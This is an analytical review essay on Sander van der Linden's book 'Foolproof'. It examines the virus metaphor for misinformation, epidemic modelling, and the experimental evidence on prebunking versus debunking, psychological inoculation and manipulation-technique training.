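# Sander van der Linden's "Foolproof": misinformation as a virus and prebunking as a vaccine

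## The book and its claim that misinformation behaves like a virus

*Foolproof* is a popular science book about why people believe false and misleading claims, how those claims spread, and what might protect people against them. Its author, Sander van der Linden, is a professor of social psychology at the University of Cambridge, where he directs the Social Decision-Making Lab. 4th Estate, a HarperCollins imprint, published the book in Britain on 16 February 2023 with the subtitle *Why We Fall for Misinformation and How to Build Immunity*. Norton published the American edition in late March with a more medical subtitle, *Why Misinformation Infects Our Minds and How to Build Immunity*.

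The book has three parts. In the first, van der Linden describes the psychology that makes people susceptible to misinformation, such as the tendency to find a claim more believable after hearing it several times. The second is about how misinformation spreads through society, especially on social media, and includes a chapter on Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. The third is about the remedy and ends with advice on inoculating friends and family.

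He was writing for a field that had grown very fast. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted 118 academic papers from 2011 with "misinformation" in their metadata, and 3,380 from 2023. Researchers still disagree about what the word covers. Van der Linden's *Misinformation*, a review article for doctors, applies it to both intentional and unintentional falsehoods; researchers who want to single out deliberate deception usually say "disinformation". Whether an accurate but misleading claim counts is a harder question, and much of the argument over the book depends on the answer.

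Debunking means correcting a claim after people have seen it, as fact-checkers do, while prebunking means warning people about the claim and refuting it beforehand. Van der Linden's method of prebunking is psychological inoculation, which he explained in an interview with Robson (2023), in *If misinformation does behave like a virus*. People first hear that someone may try to manipulate them, then see a weakened example of the manipulation together with the reasons why it is wrong. Inoculation can be fact-based, which addresses one claim, or technique-based, which addresses a method of manipulation that many false claims share.

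*Foolproof* won the American Psychological Association's William James Book Award and Harvard's Goldsmith Book Prize, both for 2024, and the bookseller Blackwell's also lists a British Psychological Society prize for popular science. Reviewers in the Guardian, the Financial Times, The Times and Nature were favorable, and Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review. Christie Aschwanden, in Undark's *Book Review* (2023), thought van der Linden was at his best when describing the problem but found much of his advice hard to act on. Troy Jollimore, in the Washington Post, disputed the virus comparison but still judged prebunking probably the best strategy available. The hostile review was by the philosopher Daniel Williams, who argued in Boston Review that the book's central ideas do not survive scrutiny. Two other philosophers, Andy Norman and Lee McIntyre, replied in Psychology Today that Williams's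 piece was "specious" and rested on a false choice between misinformation having infallible marks and being identifiable only by context. Norman has some stake in the dispute, since he gave van der Linden the label "cognitive immunologist".

### Three propositions

Van der Linden introduces his thesis through cases of people who acted on misinformation. In April 2020 Michael Whitty, a father of three from Kirkby in north-west England, set fire to a phone mast because he believed 5G was linked to the pandemic. In 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch carried a loaded rifle into a Washington pizzeria where he thought Hillary Clinton was hiding trafficked children. Anthony Antonio, a solar panel salesman who had never voted in a presidential election, lost his job, watched Fox News constantly, and joined the crowd that attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. "You can catch this disease," his lawyer said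 of the misinformation. Van der Linden agrees, though a defence lawyer has an obvious motive for blaming a client's actions on a disease.

Van der Linden and his colleagues surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Mexico and Spain in 2020 and found that between 10% and 17% in each country believed 5G was making people more susceptible to Covid-19. He also cites PolitiFact, whose fact-checkers reviewed the files of more than 400 people arrested over the Capitol attack and concluded that misinformation had shaped the beliefs and actions of at least half.

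From there he sets out three propositions:

1. There are viruses of the mind. A biological virus attaches itself to a host cell and uses the cell's machinery to make copies of itself. Misinformation, in his account, latches on to the brain in a very similar way, alters thoughts, feelings and even memories, and is then extremely hard to remove.
2. These viruses have to spread from one person to another. A misleading tweet does little without a susceptible host, but it needs no physical contact to reach the next one, which makes it more contagious than a germ.
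3. People need a psychological vaccine: a severely weakened dose of fake news, refuted in advance, from which they develop "mental antibodies".

Van der Linden means the comparison with a virus fairly literally. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), he said that researchers can apply the models that describe viruses to misinformation, sometimes with a few more parameters, and that "the main point is that it's literal". But the analogy involves separate claims about what happens inside a mind, what happens in a population, and what would help, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. A rumour could spread through a town exactly as measles does without doing anything virus-like in anyone's head. The case for the analogy is best for spread, which is what the mathematics describes.

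### How the epidemic model works

The standard model sorts a population of N people into three groups. The susceptible (S) have not yet taken up the claim but could. The infected (I) are now passing it on. The recovered (R) have stopped and will not start again. Hence the name SIR. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, write it for misinformation as three rates of change:

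dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the transmission rate. Each active sharer makes β contacts a day that would win over a susceptible person, but only a fraction S/N of those contacts are with people who are still susceptible, so the I active sharers recruit βSI/N new ones a day. The rate at which sharers stop is γ, so a sharer stays active for 1/γ days on average. If a tenth of them stop each day, that average is ten days.

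At the start, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and one sharer recruits β people a day for 1/γ days. Multiplying these gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. The claim spreads if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

If a share p of the population is immune beforehand, only a fraction 1 − p of contacts can succeed, so each sharer recruits R0(1 − p) others. This number drops below 1 once p exceeds 1 − 1/R0, a value epidemiologists call the herd immunity threshold.

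For example, if R0 were 2, the threshold would be 1 − 1/2, or 50%. A vaccine that protects 80% of those who receive it would reach that threshold if 62.5% of the population took it, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A vaccine that protects 40% could not reach it even if everyone were vaccinated, because 60% would remain susceptible and each sharer would still recruit 1.2 others. The outbreak would still happen, though it would be slower and smaller.

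Van der Linden extends the analogy to "psychological herd immunity". In his summary of the book, he reports that computer simulations using data from his group's experiments showed it to be possible in theory. *IPSR Model* (2025) adds a group of prebunked people who become spreaders at a lower rate; if prebunking reaches everyone and that rate falls to zero, R0 drops below 1. In *Misinformation really does spread like a virus*, an essay reprinted by Scientific American, Grimes and van der Linden (2024) plotted the spread of misinformation through a population in which each exposure has a 10% chance of infecting someone, debunking is 5% effective and prebunking is about twice as effective. Prebunking contains the outbreak in their graph. These models show what would follow if prebunking worked to a given degree, but they cannot show that it does, because its effectiveness is an input.

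### What the published reproduction numbers measure

The best-known estimates for social media come from Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic*. They collected about 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about the new coronavirus on five platforms from 1 January to 14 February 2020. They fitted two models to the growth in the number of people posting, SIR and a simpler model that only describes the growth curve. They also compared how many reactions posts received when they linked to unreliable sources and when they linked to reliable ones.

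| Platform | R0, SIR model | R0, growth-curve model | Reactions per unreliable post, relative to a reliable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 2.2–2.5 | 1.42–1.52 | 3.9 |
| Reddit | 2.4–2.8 | 1.44–1.51 | 0.55 |
| YouTube | 3.2–3.5 | 1.56–1.70 | 0.35 |
| Twitter | 4.0–5.1 | 1.65–2.06 | 0.97 |
| Instagram | 110–160 | 2.02–2.64 | not measured |

Every R0 value is above 1, and van der Linden cites findings of this kind as a sign that the platforms could host an infodemic, the World Health Organization's word for an epidemic of information. But Cinelli and colleagues counted users as infected once they started posting about Covid-19 at all, whether they shared official hygiene advice or blamed 5G. In his summary of the book, van der Linden instead describes R0 as the number of people who will start posting fake news after contact with an infectious person. When Cinelli and colleagues separated posts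 by source, those from questionable and reliable sources grew at the same pace on each platform. Gab, a lightly moderated network with a far-right user base, stands out in the table for its users' reactions to unreliable posts, but its R0 in the SIR model is the lowest of the five platforms.

The estimates also vary too much to guide a vaccination campaign. For Twitter, the SIR estimate implies a herd immunity threshold of 75% to 80%, while the growth-curve estimate from the same data implies 39% to 51%. Sikosana and colleagues fitted transmission and recovery rates of 0.204 and 0.139 to Covid-19 misinformation on Twitter between March and July 2020. The ratio of these rates gives an R0 of about 1.5 and a threshold near 32%. Instagram's SIR value, higher than any known for a real disease, results from fitting a smooth model to a sudden jump in users.

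Some of the trouble comes from the basic SIR model's assumption that everyone mixes with everyone at a constant rate. With R0 = 2, an unchecked outbreak in this model eventually reaches about 80% of the population. Sikosana and colleagues point out that misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. They let the transmission rate vary with the mood, length and popularity of posts, which cut the error on their main Twitter dataset by 5.5%. The same change made little difference on a collection of health forum discussions, where 57% of users were still susceptible at the end. Johnson and Velásquez (2020), in *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula*, argue that the usual rule of keeping R below 1 does not apply to misinformation, because online communities form and drop links to each other about as fast as the content moves. People also do not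 mix evenly. Knowable Magazine reports that 0.1% of users were the source of 80% of the misinformation.

Van der Linden has an answer to most of this. The psychologists Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke called the metaphor alarmist in *Comparing misinformation to a virus is neither accurate nor useful*. Van der Linden replied in *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful* that many models of infection already allow for uneven susceptibility, near-immunity and repeated exposure, and that modellers only have to adjust the parameters. Some rumours infect people at first contact, while vaccine hesitancy may need many exposures from trusted people. His reply seems right as far as it goes, since a model can be sound even if its simplest version is crude.

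His critics' second article, *The virus metaphor for misinformation is flawed*, makes a better objection. They accept that epidemic models fit the spread of misinformation. But the models also fit the popularity of songs and the growth of church membership, and nobody classes those as diseases. The result from Cinelli and colleagues raises the same problem for van der Linden. If reliable and unreliable news spread alike, the fit reflects how people share things and gives no reason to class falsehood in particular as a disease.

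### How much misinformation there is

Williams's main argument is that the virus comparison fails whether misinformation is defined narrowly or broadly. Researchers can identify a virus and sequence its strains, but they have no agreed test for misinformation, so anyone who speaks of an epidemic has to choose what to count. If they count only plainly false content, Williams says, there is no epidemic, because such content makes up a tiny part of what most people in the well-studied Western countries read and watch, and a small minority of conspiracy theorists and partisans consumes most of it. If they count whatever is misleading, misinformation is everywhere, including in the mainstream press, since all news is a selection of unusual and attention-grabbing events. It is then no longer a distinct contagion that can be separated from ordinary information.

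The book defines misinformation broadly, although Williams says that it uses the narrow definition, like most of the field. Van der Linden told Columbia Journalism Review that estimates of 1% or so rest on a "ridiculous definition" covering only entirely fabricated stories, and that the real issue is biased or manipulated news built around a grain of truth. His example, which he says is also in the book, is a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. The doctor did die, and the authorities were investigating, but the headline misleads by implying that the two events were connected. The extract from the book that Cambridge published also uses the broad definition. In it, van der Linden counts Donald Trump's "false or misleading" claims together and writes of misleading tweets as well as fake headlines. Williams's verdict that misinformation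 is rare "on the relatively narrow definition" van der Linden uses therefore doesn't apply to the book's actual definition.

Van der Linden is more exposed to the other half of the dilemma. Every statement in the Tribune headline is accurate, so to call it misinformation, someone has to judge what readers will infer and whether the editor should have prevented it, and reasonable people will disagree. The harms in the extract come mostly from fabricated stories about 5G radiation, the pizzeria, child kidnappers in India, and toxic alcohol as a coronavirus cure in Iran. Misinformation is common under the broad definition, but most of the evidence that it kills people falls under the narrow one, so he would need to show that the much larger volume of slanted material does comparable damage. He prefers to look for techniques of manipulation instead of falsehood, but Williams objects to that too,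 arguing that honest speakers use the same techniques.

Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues defend the concern about prevalence more carefully in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*. (Stephan Lewandowsky has worked with van der Linden on prebunking videos.) They grant that obvious fake news is a small part of the average Western media diet. But the usual counts cover only websites known for fabricated stories, so they miss the selective use of true facts in respectable outlets. They also miss what Tay and colleagues call narrative gist, in which several sources contribute to one false story and its outline reaches people who never saw any of them. Both points are sound, but they show only that the true amount is unknown, not that it is large.

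### Whether people catch it

Williams argues that misinformation, unlike a virus, usually needs its host's consent. People look for content that justifies what they already believe, flatters their group or annoys their opponents, and producers earn money and status by supplying it. He calls this a marketplace of rationalizations. Van der Linden gives a chapter to this kind of motivated thinking, but in Williams's view he does not see that it weakens the comparison with infection, since people do not seek out viruses. Followers may also back a leader whose statements they know are false, in which case teaching them to spot falsehoods would change little.

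People seem to be fairly hard to fool when they do not want to believe something. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They were also better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations, so their mistakes leaned towards disbelief. In the studies with individual data, about 80% of people could tell true from false to some degree, and 59% leaned towards scepticism. Politics did not measurably change how well participants told the two apart, but it made them much more doubtful of any news that suited the other side. If people generally lean towards disbelief, a treatment that makes them more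 suspicious may address the wrong problem.

This evidence against the book has limits. Asking people to rate accuracy makes them pay attention to accuracy, which they may not do while scrolling. Nearly all the false items were stories that fact-checkers had already picked out, and this choice affects the results a great deal. In three papers in the collection, which took headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had 10,170 American participants in all, people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. Pfänder and Altay themselves think the sceptical lean probably depends on which false news researchers select. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against the idea that most people fall for blatant fakes, but it provides little evidence about headlines like the Tribune's, which van der Linden regards as the larger problem. He also notes, in his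 reply to Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, that people barely beat chance at identifying deepfakes and that repetition makes false claims more believable for about 85% of a typical sample.

The remaining dispute is over causes. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Williams argues that misinformation is often a symptom of a deeper public malaise, in which people distrust scientists and governments for reasons to do with economics, identity and institutional failure, and false beliefs follow. Tay and colleagues reply that something is a cause if the world would be different without it, all else being equal. If misinformation were merely a symptom, removing all of it would change nothing. They find this implausible because the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism would hardly have spread without a fraudulent study and the press coverage it received. Other conditions may also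 be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire, but we still say that the match caused the fire. A symptom can also be a cause, as when distrust makes people receptive to false claims, which then deepen the distrust.

They also have some real-world evidence for this. The position of cable channels varies randomly between American localities and affects what people watch. Researchers have used this variation to show that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. Self-selection cannot explain the result, because viewers did not choose the channel order.

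The counterfactual argument refutes the claim that misinformation has no effects of its own, but few people hold that view, and Williams, who says only "often", is not one of them. The argument doesn't establish how large the effects are. It would apply equally to advertising or sermons, so it doesn't specifically support the virus analogy. It does support acting against misinformation while the deeper problems remain unsolved.

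Van der Linden told Robson, "If misinformation does behave like a virus, then we can also create a vaccine." *The virus metaphor for misinformation is flawed* rightly calls this a non sequitur, since misinformation could spread like a virus even if the mind had nothing like an immune system to train. Jollimore could doubt the metaphor and still favour prebunking, because whether advance warnings help people can be tested separately, and psychologists have been doing so by experiment since William McGuire first proposed a vaccine against brainwashing.

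## Why the book prefers prebunking to debunking

Van der Linden does not want to abolish fact-checking. In an interview with Yuhas, *There’s a Psychological ‘Vaccine’ against Misinformation*, he said that prebunking is "not a panacea" but a good first line of defence, and that debunking helps too. His case for acting early has three premises:

1. Repetition makes a claim feel true (the illusory truth effect), so each exposure before a correction does some harm.
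2. A correction does not undo all of the harm, because the claim goes on shaping people's reasoning (the continued influence effect).
3. Corrections arrive late and reach few of the people who need them.

### The evidence for the premises

Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand tested the illusory truth effect in 2018 with real fake-news headlines in their original Facebook format. Participants rated headlines they had seen once before as more accurate than new ones, both in the same session and a week later. The effect held even when a label said that fact-checkers disputed the story. Repetition did not make completely absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues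 (2025), adds that belief rises most over the first few exposures, which is a reason to step in early.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example of the continued influence effect. In its second experiment, which had 620 American participants, most groups read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, containing invented experts and statistics. One of these groups then read a fact-check saying that the evidence was largely incorrect and summarising the usual criticisms of the theory. A control group read only a few neutral sentences about economics. Everyone then rated statements such as that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. The fact-checked group relied on the article less than people who received no correction,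 but still more than the control group.

On the third premise, *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, an article van der Linden co-wrote in 2020, points out that fact-checks tend to spread more slowly on social media than misinformation. It cites a Politico review that found Facebook's fact-checking did little to keep coronavirus conspiracy theories out of private groups. The APA statement adds that people inclined to believe a false claim often avoid its correction, and that checking a claim takes far longer than making one up.

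These premises are well supported, but they only show that debunking has weaknesses, which prebunking may share. As the APA statement acknowledges, people usually have to opt in to a prebunk, so it could easily miss the same people who avoid fact-checks. Fact-based prebunking also requires knowing about the false claim in advance, and fact-checkers rarely do. Undark describes an exception from the book, in which American intelligence officials announced early in 2022 that Russian propagandists were preparing a fake video of Ukrainian aggression.

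The second premise also relies on the wrong comparison. Experiments on continued influence compare corrected people with people who never encountered the claim. But prebunked people encounter it later, so the relevant comparison is between how well a refutation works before exposure and how well it works after.

### From prisoners of war to "therapeutic" inoculation

After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners of war chose to move to communist China instead of going home. Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024) recounts that many Americans blamed brainwashing. Experts recommended teaching young people more about American ideals. The psychologist William McGuire thought instead that the prisoners were vulnerable because they had never met the arguments against those ideals. He compared them to someone raised in an "aseptic" environment who looks healthy until exposed to a large dose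 of a virus.

To test this, McGuire needed beliefs that his students had never heard anyone question. He chose four cultural truisms, among them that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that antibiotics have hugely benefited humankind. When students read an attack on a truism, such as the claim that antibiotics had led to deadly resistant strains, their belief in it could fall drastically. Other students first read an essay that set out the counterarguments and refuted them, and their belief fell much less. McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis also tried an essay that only gave arguments for the truism, which is roughly what more lessons in American ideals would have done, but it protected students far less well.

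McGuire believed that inoculation worked only for beliefs people had never heard challenged. That would rule out most of the misinformation van der Linden worries about, since most adults have already heard claims that vaccines are dangerous or that climate scientists disagree. Van der Linden read McGuire's papers as a student at Yale and decided that the restriction was a mistake. He writes in *Foolproof* that people in the real world are at different stages of infection and that "inoculation can both work as a preventative and therapeutic agent". He describes this as the closest he ever came to a "lightbulb" moment.

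Therapeutic inoculation, which is given to people who have already encountered the misinformation, makes the method much more widely usable but weakens the argument for preferring it to debunking. The illusory truth and continued influence effects are reasons to reach people before the misinformation does. Someone who already half believes a claim has been exposed to it, so a message that refutes it is effectively a correction. It differs from an ordinary debunk mainly in warning about the people behind the claim and preparing the listener for the next encounter.

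The two steps, a warning and a weakened dose, are the same in either case. In McGuire's theory, the warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend what they believe, and the weakened dose gives them counterarguments. Van der Linden and his colleague Jon Roozenbeek wrote in the medical journal JAMA that the aim is "to raise eyebrows (antibodies) without convincing (infecting)".

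These steps don't depend on whether the protected belief is true. Jollimore objected in his review that bad actors can inoculate people too. A corrupt politician could tell supporters that journalists are about to smear him, then give them a weak version of the accusation and a rebuttal. The inoculated students in McGuire's own experiments were also resisting an argument that was partly right, since antibiotics do produce resistant bacteria.

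### The 2017 climate experiment

Van der Linden became well known for the first test of his version, reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017). The researchers first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about six common arguments used by opponents of climate science. Respondents found the claim that there is no scientific consensus on human-caused climate change both the most familiar and the most persuasive. The main experiment therefore used a real petition, the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project, as its misinformation. Its website claims that over 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement denying that there is evidence of catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide.

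The 2,167 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Before and after reading the materials, they estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The consensus message was a pie chart showing that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The general inoculation warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement, and repeated that climate scientists hardly disagree. The detailed inoculation added that some of the petition's signatories were fake, including Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% had a background in climate science. According to Skeptical Science's *Inoculation theory*, it also pointed out that 31,000 people are less than 0.3% of US science graduates since 1970.

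| What participants saw, in order | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle (control group) | 72.18 | 72.53 | +0.35 |
| Consensus message | 70.58 | 90.30 | +19.72 |
| Petition | 72.04 | 63.05 | −8.99 |
| Consensus message, petition | 73.48 | 72.99 | −0.51 |
| Consensus message, general inoculation, petition | 73.29 | 79.76 | +6.47 |
| Consensus message, general and detailed inoculation, petition | 71.23 | 83.94 | +12.71 |

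Popular accounts take different numbers from this table. Pulitzer Center reports that estimates rose from about 70% to about 84%, which is the result for the detailed inoculation with the starting point rounded. Undark's gains of 6.5 and 13 points are the changes in the two inoculated groups. The rise came from the consensus message, though both accounts can give the impression that inoculation produced it. The message added almost 20 points when nothing contradicted it. Without inoculation, the petition eliminated that gain, while the general inoculation preserved about a third of it and the detailed inoculation about two thirds.

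The method worked across party lines. Republicans who saw the consensus message and then the petition lowered their estimates by 8 points. Republicans who also received the detailed inoculation between the two raised their estimates by almost 11 points, about as much as Democrats did.

The experiment is good evidence that a prepared audience resists this petition better. But the inoculated groups heard twice that scientists agree, and no group heard it twice without a warning, so some of the benefit may have come from repetition. The inoculation also protected only the belief that scientists agree. The messages had no notable effect on whether participants themselves thought that climate change was happening and human-caused, or on how much they worried about it. Most importantly for the book's argument, nobody received a debunk after the petition, so the study cannot show that prebunking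 works better than debunking.

### Trials that compare the two

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe the evidence comparing prebunking with debunking as mixed and cite one study on each side. For debunking, they cite *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), in which 2,683 participants saw 18 true and 18 false headlines. A tag saying "true" or "false" appeared just before, alongside or just after each headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags. Tags after the headline cut errors by 25.3%, and tags alongside it cut them by 8.6%. Tags before the headline increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

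Brashier and colleagues suggest that a late tag works as feedback, because people judge a headline, find out whether they were right, and remember the answer. If they know beforehand that the headline is false, they may barely read it. A defender of the book could fairly object that a one-word tag is not an inoculation, since it gives no reasons. But the tags isolate the effect of timing, and the book's argument is largely about timing. If reaching people first were better in itself, the early tags should have worked best.

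*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021), the study cited for prebunking, gives it little support. Participants saw 12 true headlines and three invented ones. Depending on the group, a warning covered each invented headline until the reader clicked, sat underneath it, or appeared on the next page. At first, people warned beforehand believed the invented headlines much less than people warned afterwards. But the people warned afterwards had given their ratings before the warning appeared, so this shows only that a warning works better than no warning. Two weeks later, 418 participants rated the headlines again with no warnings, and these two groups no longer differed significantly. By then the average participant accepted 1.36 of the three invented headlines as true, although everyone had learned in the first session that all three were false.

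*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) tested more realistic prebunks on 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Everyone read a misleading article about climate change or Covid-19. Some first read a prebunk explaining common misleading strategies, and others read a debunk refuting the article afterwards. Both methods helped, but debunks reduced agreement with the false claim slightly more and cut the proportion of people willing to share the article approvingly by an extra 3 percentage points. The methods did equally well on the article's credibility and on people's willingness to share it critically. One finding favours prebunking. Among people who distrusted the European Union, a debunk lowered the article's credibility less if it carried the European Commission's name, and the trial found no such pattern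 for prebunks.

Spearing and colleagues also tested a prebunk for their economics article that explained why text written by AI can be biased or invented. It lowered people's trust in such text in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. The fact-check did, but the difference between the two methods was not significant, and the prebunk contained no economic counterarguments. Only the group that received both relied on the article no more than the control group did, within the experiment's margin of error. These results support combining the methods more than choosing between them.

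For conspiracy theories, the APA statement cites a 2023 review that found larger effects for prebunking than for debunking. A recent meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, gives less reason to rank prebunking first. It pools 273 results from 56 samples, with 27,996 participants, and finds a small average reduction in belief of 0.16 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Practices such as fact-checking the conspiracy claims and tailoring the message to particular beliefs could raise this above 0.3. It rates 82% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, so any ranking based on them is uncertain.

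In a much larger comparison in 2023, the psychologist Lisa Fazio, with David Rand and Stephan Lewandowsky, assigned more than 33,000 people to one of nine interventions or to none. Fazio told Pulitzer Center that inoculation was better than about half of the others at discouraging people from sharing misinformation, and about as good as the rest at helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

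The APA statement nevertheless calls prebunking the "first line of defense", while also recommending that health professionals debunk often and repeatedly. Van der Linden was its lead author, but his six co-authors, some of whom specialise in corrections, agreed to every recommendation. It is odd that the statement puts one intervention first, because it also says that researchers "have yet to compare" the outcomes of the various interventions. In the direct comparisons above, debunking does slightly better than prebunking. Prebunking may still be the better policy if it is cheaper or covers more claims at once, but the experiments on timing do not establish that.

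### How long protection lasts

A prebunk has to keep working until the misinformation arrives. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, including van der Linden, measured how long the effect lasts in five experiments with 11,759 participants (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025).

The researchers first repeated the petition experiment. Immediately after reading an inoculation text, participants were 0.74 standard deviations better protected than a control group. This advantage fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, when the statistical evidence for it was weak. People who reread the text after eight days had an advantage of 0.48 at 29 days, but this was not significantly better than a single reading. Bad News, an online game about manipulation techniques, initially gave players an advantage of 0.78. The effect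 was no longer significant after nine days, and a booster game did not restore it at 29 days.

A short video about emotional manipulation had a smaller initial effect, 0.30, but 0.23 of it remained after 29 days. A booster video that re-explained the technique raised the effect to 0.44, while one that only repeated the warning left it at 0.26. The paper is inconsistent here, since according to its discussion section the video effects lost significance within two weeks.

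Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their protection better than how motivated they felt to resist. This fits poorly with McGuire's theory, which attributes much of the protection to the feeling of threat. It also makes prebunking look more like debunking, because the APA statement names forgetting as the main reason corrections fade. Corrections can last too, and the statement cites a study in which one still had some effect up to two years later.

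Maertens and colleagues themselves caution that psychological inoculation protects people less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster. The fading matters for van der Linden's hopes of herd immunity because the basic epidemic model assumes that immunity is permanent. A population that forgets its prebunks within weeks would fall back below the herd immunity threshold unless someone kept supplying boosters.

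### Advice for readers

*Foolproof* condenses its practical lessons into 11 "antigens". Christie Aschwanden complained in Undark that they read more like observations about misinformation than steps anyone could take. Antigen 4 is to minimise the continued influence of misinformation, because it grows more influential the longer it stays in the brain, but the book says little about how. Antigen 2 is to create an environment where people "strive to be accurate rather than political". That may be good advice for the owner of a social network, but an ordinary reader can hardly act on it.

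She was also unconvinced by the closing chapter on friends and family. She doubted that fact-based inoculation had ever won over anybody's conspiracy-minded uncle, and thought van der Linden's suggestion of delivering a prebunk through stand-up comedy would suit very few people. The uncle is also a hard case for the theory because he needs therapeutic inoculation from a relative he may have been arguing with for years, whereas participants in the climate experiment read a text from strangers on a screen. Danielle Lee Tomson of the University of Washington told Pulitzer Center that the virus metaphor is itself an obstacle, because she cannot have a conversation with people she sees as disease vectors.

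In van der Linden's experience, in both research and private life, people resist less when he exposes a manipulation technique than when he tells them the facts. Aschwanden agreed that exposing techniques might be easier to put into practice.

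## Training people to recognise manipulation techniques

Because fact-based inoculation needs a new refutation for every false claim, van der Linden moved on to technique-based inoculation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for the change. The facts are often hard to establish, especially in politics, but a trainer can explain what a false dilemma is without taking sides in any current dispute.

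Van der Linden calls the structure that these techniques give to misinformation its "DNA". He breaks it down into six parts, whose initials spell DEPICT:

- Discrediting: attacking the source of a criticism to draw attention away from the accusation.
- Emotion: playing on feelings such as fear and moral outrage.
- Polarisation: moving people away from the political centre.
- Impersonation: posing as an expert or a legitimate news outlet.
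- Conspiracy: blaming events on a secret plot.
- Trolling: provoking people on purpose to get a reaction.

### The Bad News game

In Bad News, which van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek released in 2018, players run a fake news operation. They choose which stories to post while watching meters for followers and credibility, and they lose if their credibility falls to zero. They earn a badge for each of the six techniques, and a full game takes about 15 minutes. The examples are deliberately silly to keep the dose weak. In one that Pulitzer Center describes, an official-looking account in the name of Joe Bideñ announces that Canada is now called North North Dakota. The group later made Go Viral!, a five-minute game about Covid-19, and Harmony Square, in which players set the residents of a peaceful town against each other over a pineapple statue.

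To test Bad News, the researchers ask people to rate the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). They write the false headlines themselves because, van der Linden says, people might recognise fake stories that have already circulated. Their example of the conspiracy technique is a tweet saying that "a small group of rich bankers" is manipulating the Bitcoin exchange rate, with the hashtag #InvestigateNow. If a player rates this tweet 4 before the game and 3 afterwards, the researchers count that as an improvement.

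The book's main result comes from a dataset of about 15,000 trials. On average, players lowered their ratings of the false headlines by about half a point, according to Undark. Van der Linden writes that everyone got better at spotting misinformation and that the people who did worst at first improved the most. But this study had no control group, and people who do unusually badly on a first test tend to do better on a second one whatever happens in between. A later experiment with 198 people added a control group by having about half of them play Tetris. The Bad News players lowered their ratings of 18 false tweets by more than the Tetris players did.

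### The video experiments

Not everyone wants to play a game, so the group also made videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five cartoons of about 90 seconds each, which cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and ad hominem attacks. These techniques only partly overlap with those in DEPICT. Each video gives the usual warning and refutation, with a harmless example such as an incoherent argument from the animated series *Family Guy*.

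The researchers tested each video in a separate experiment with between 1,072 and 1,095 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to watch either the inoculation video or one about freezer burn. Participants then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, they saw at random either a version that used the technique or a similar one that did not. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives the difference in discernment between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

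| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
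| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos clearly teach people to recognise the techniques. They have smaller effects on trust and sharing, which matter more for stopping misinformation. The experiments also do not test whether people can tell truth from falsehood, because the manipulative posts were not necessarily false.

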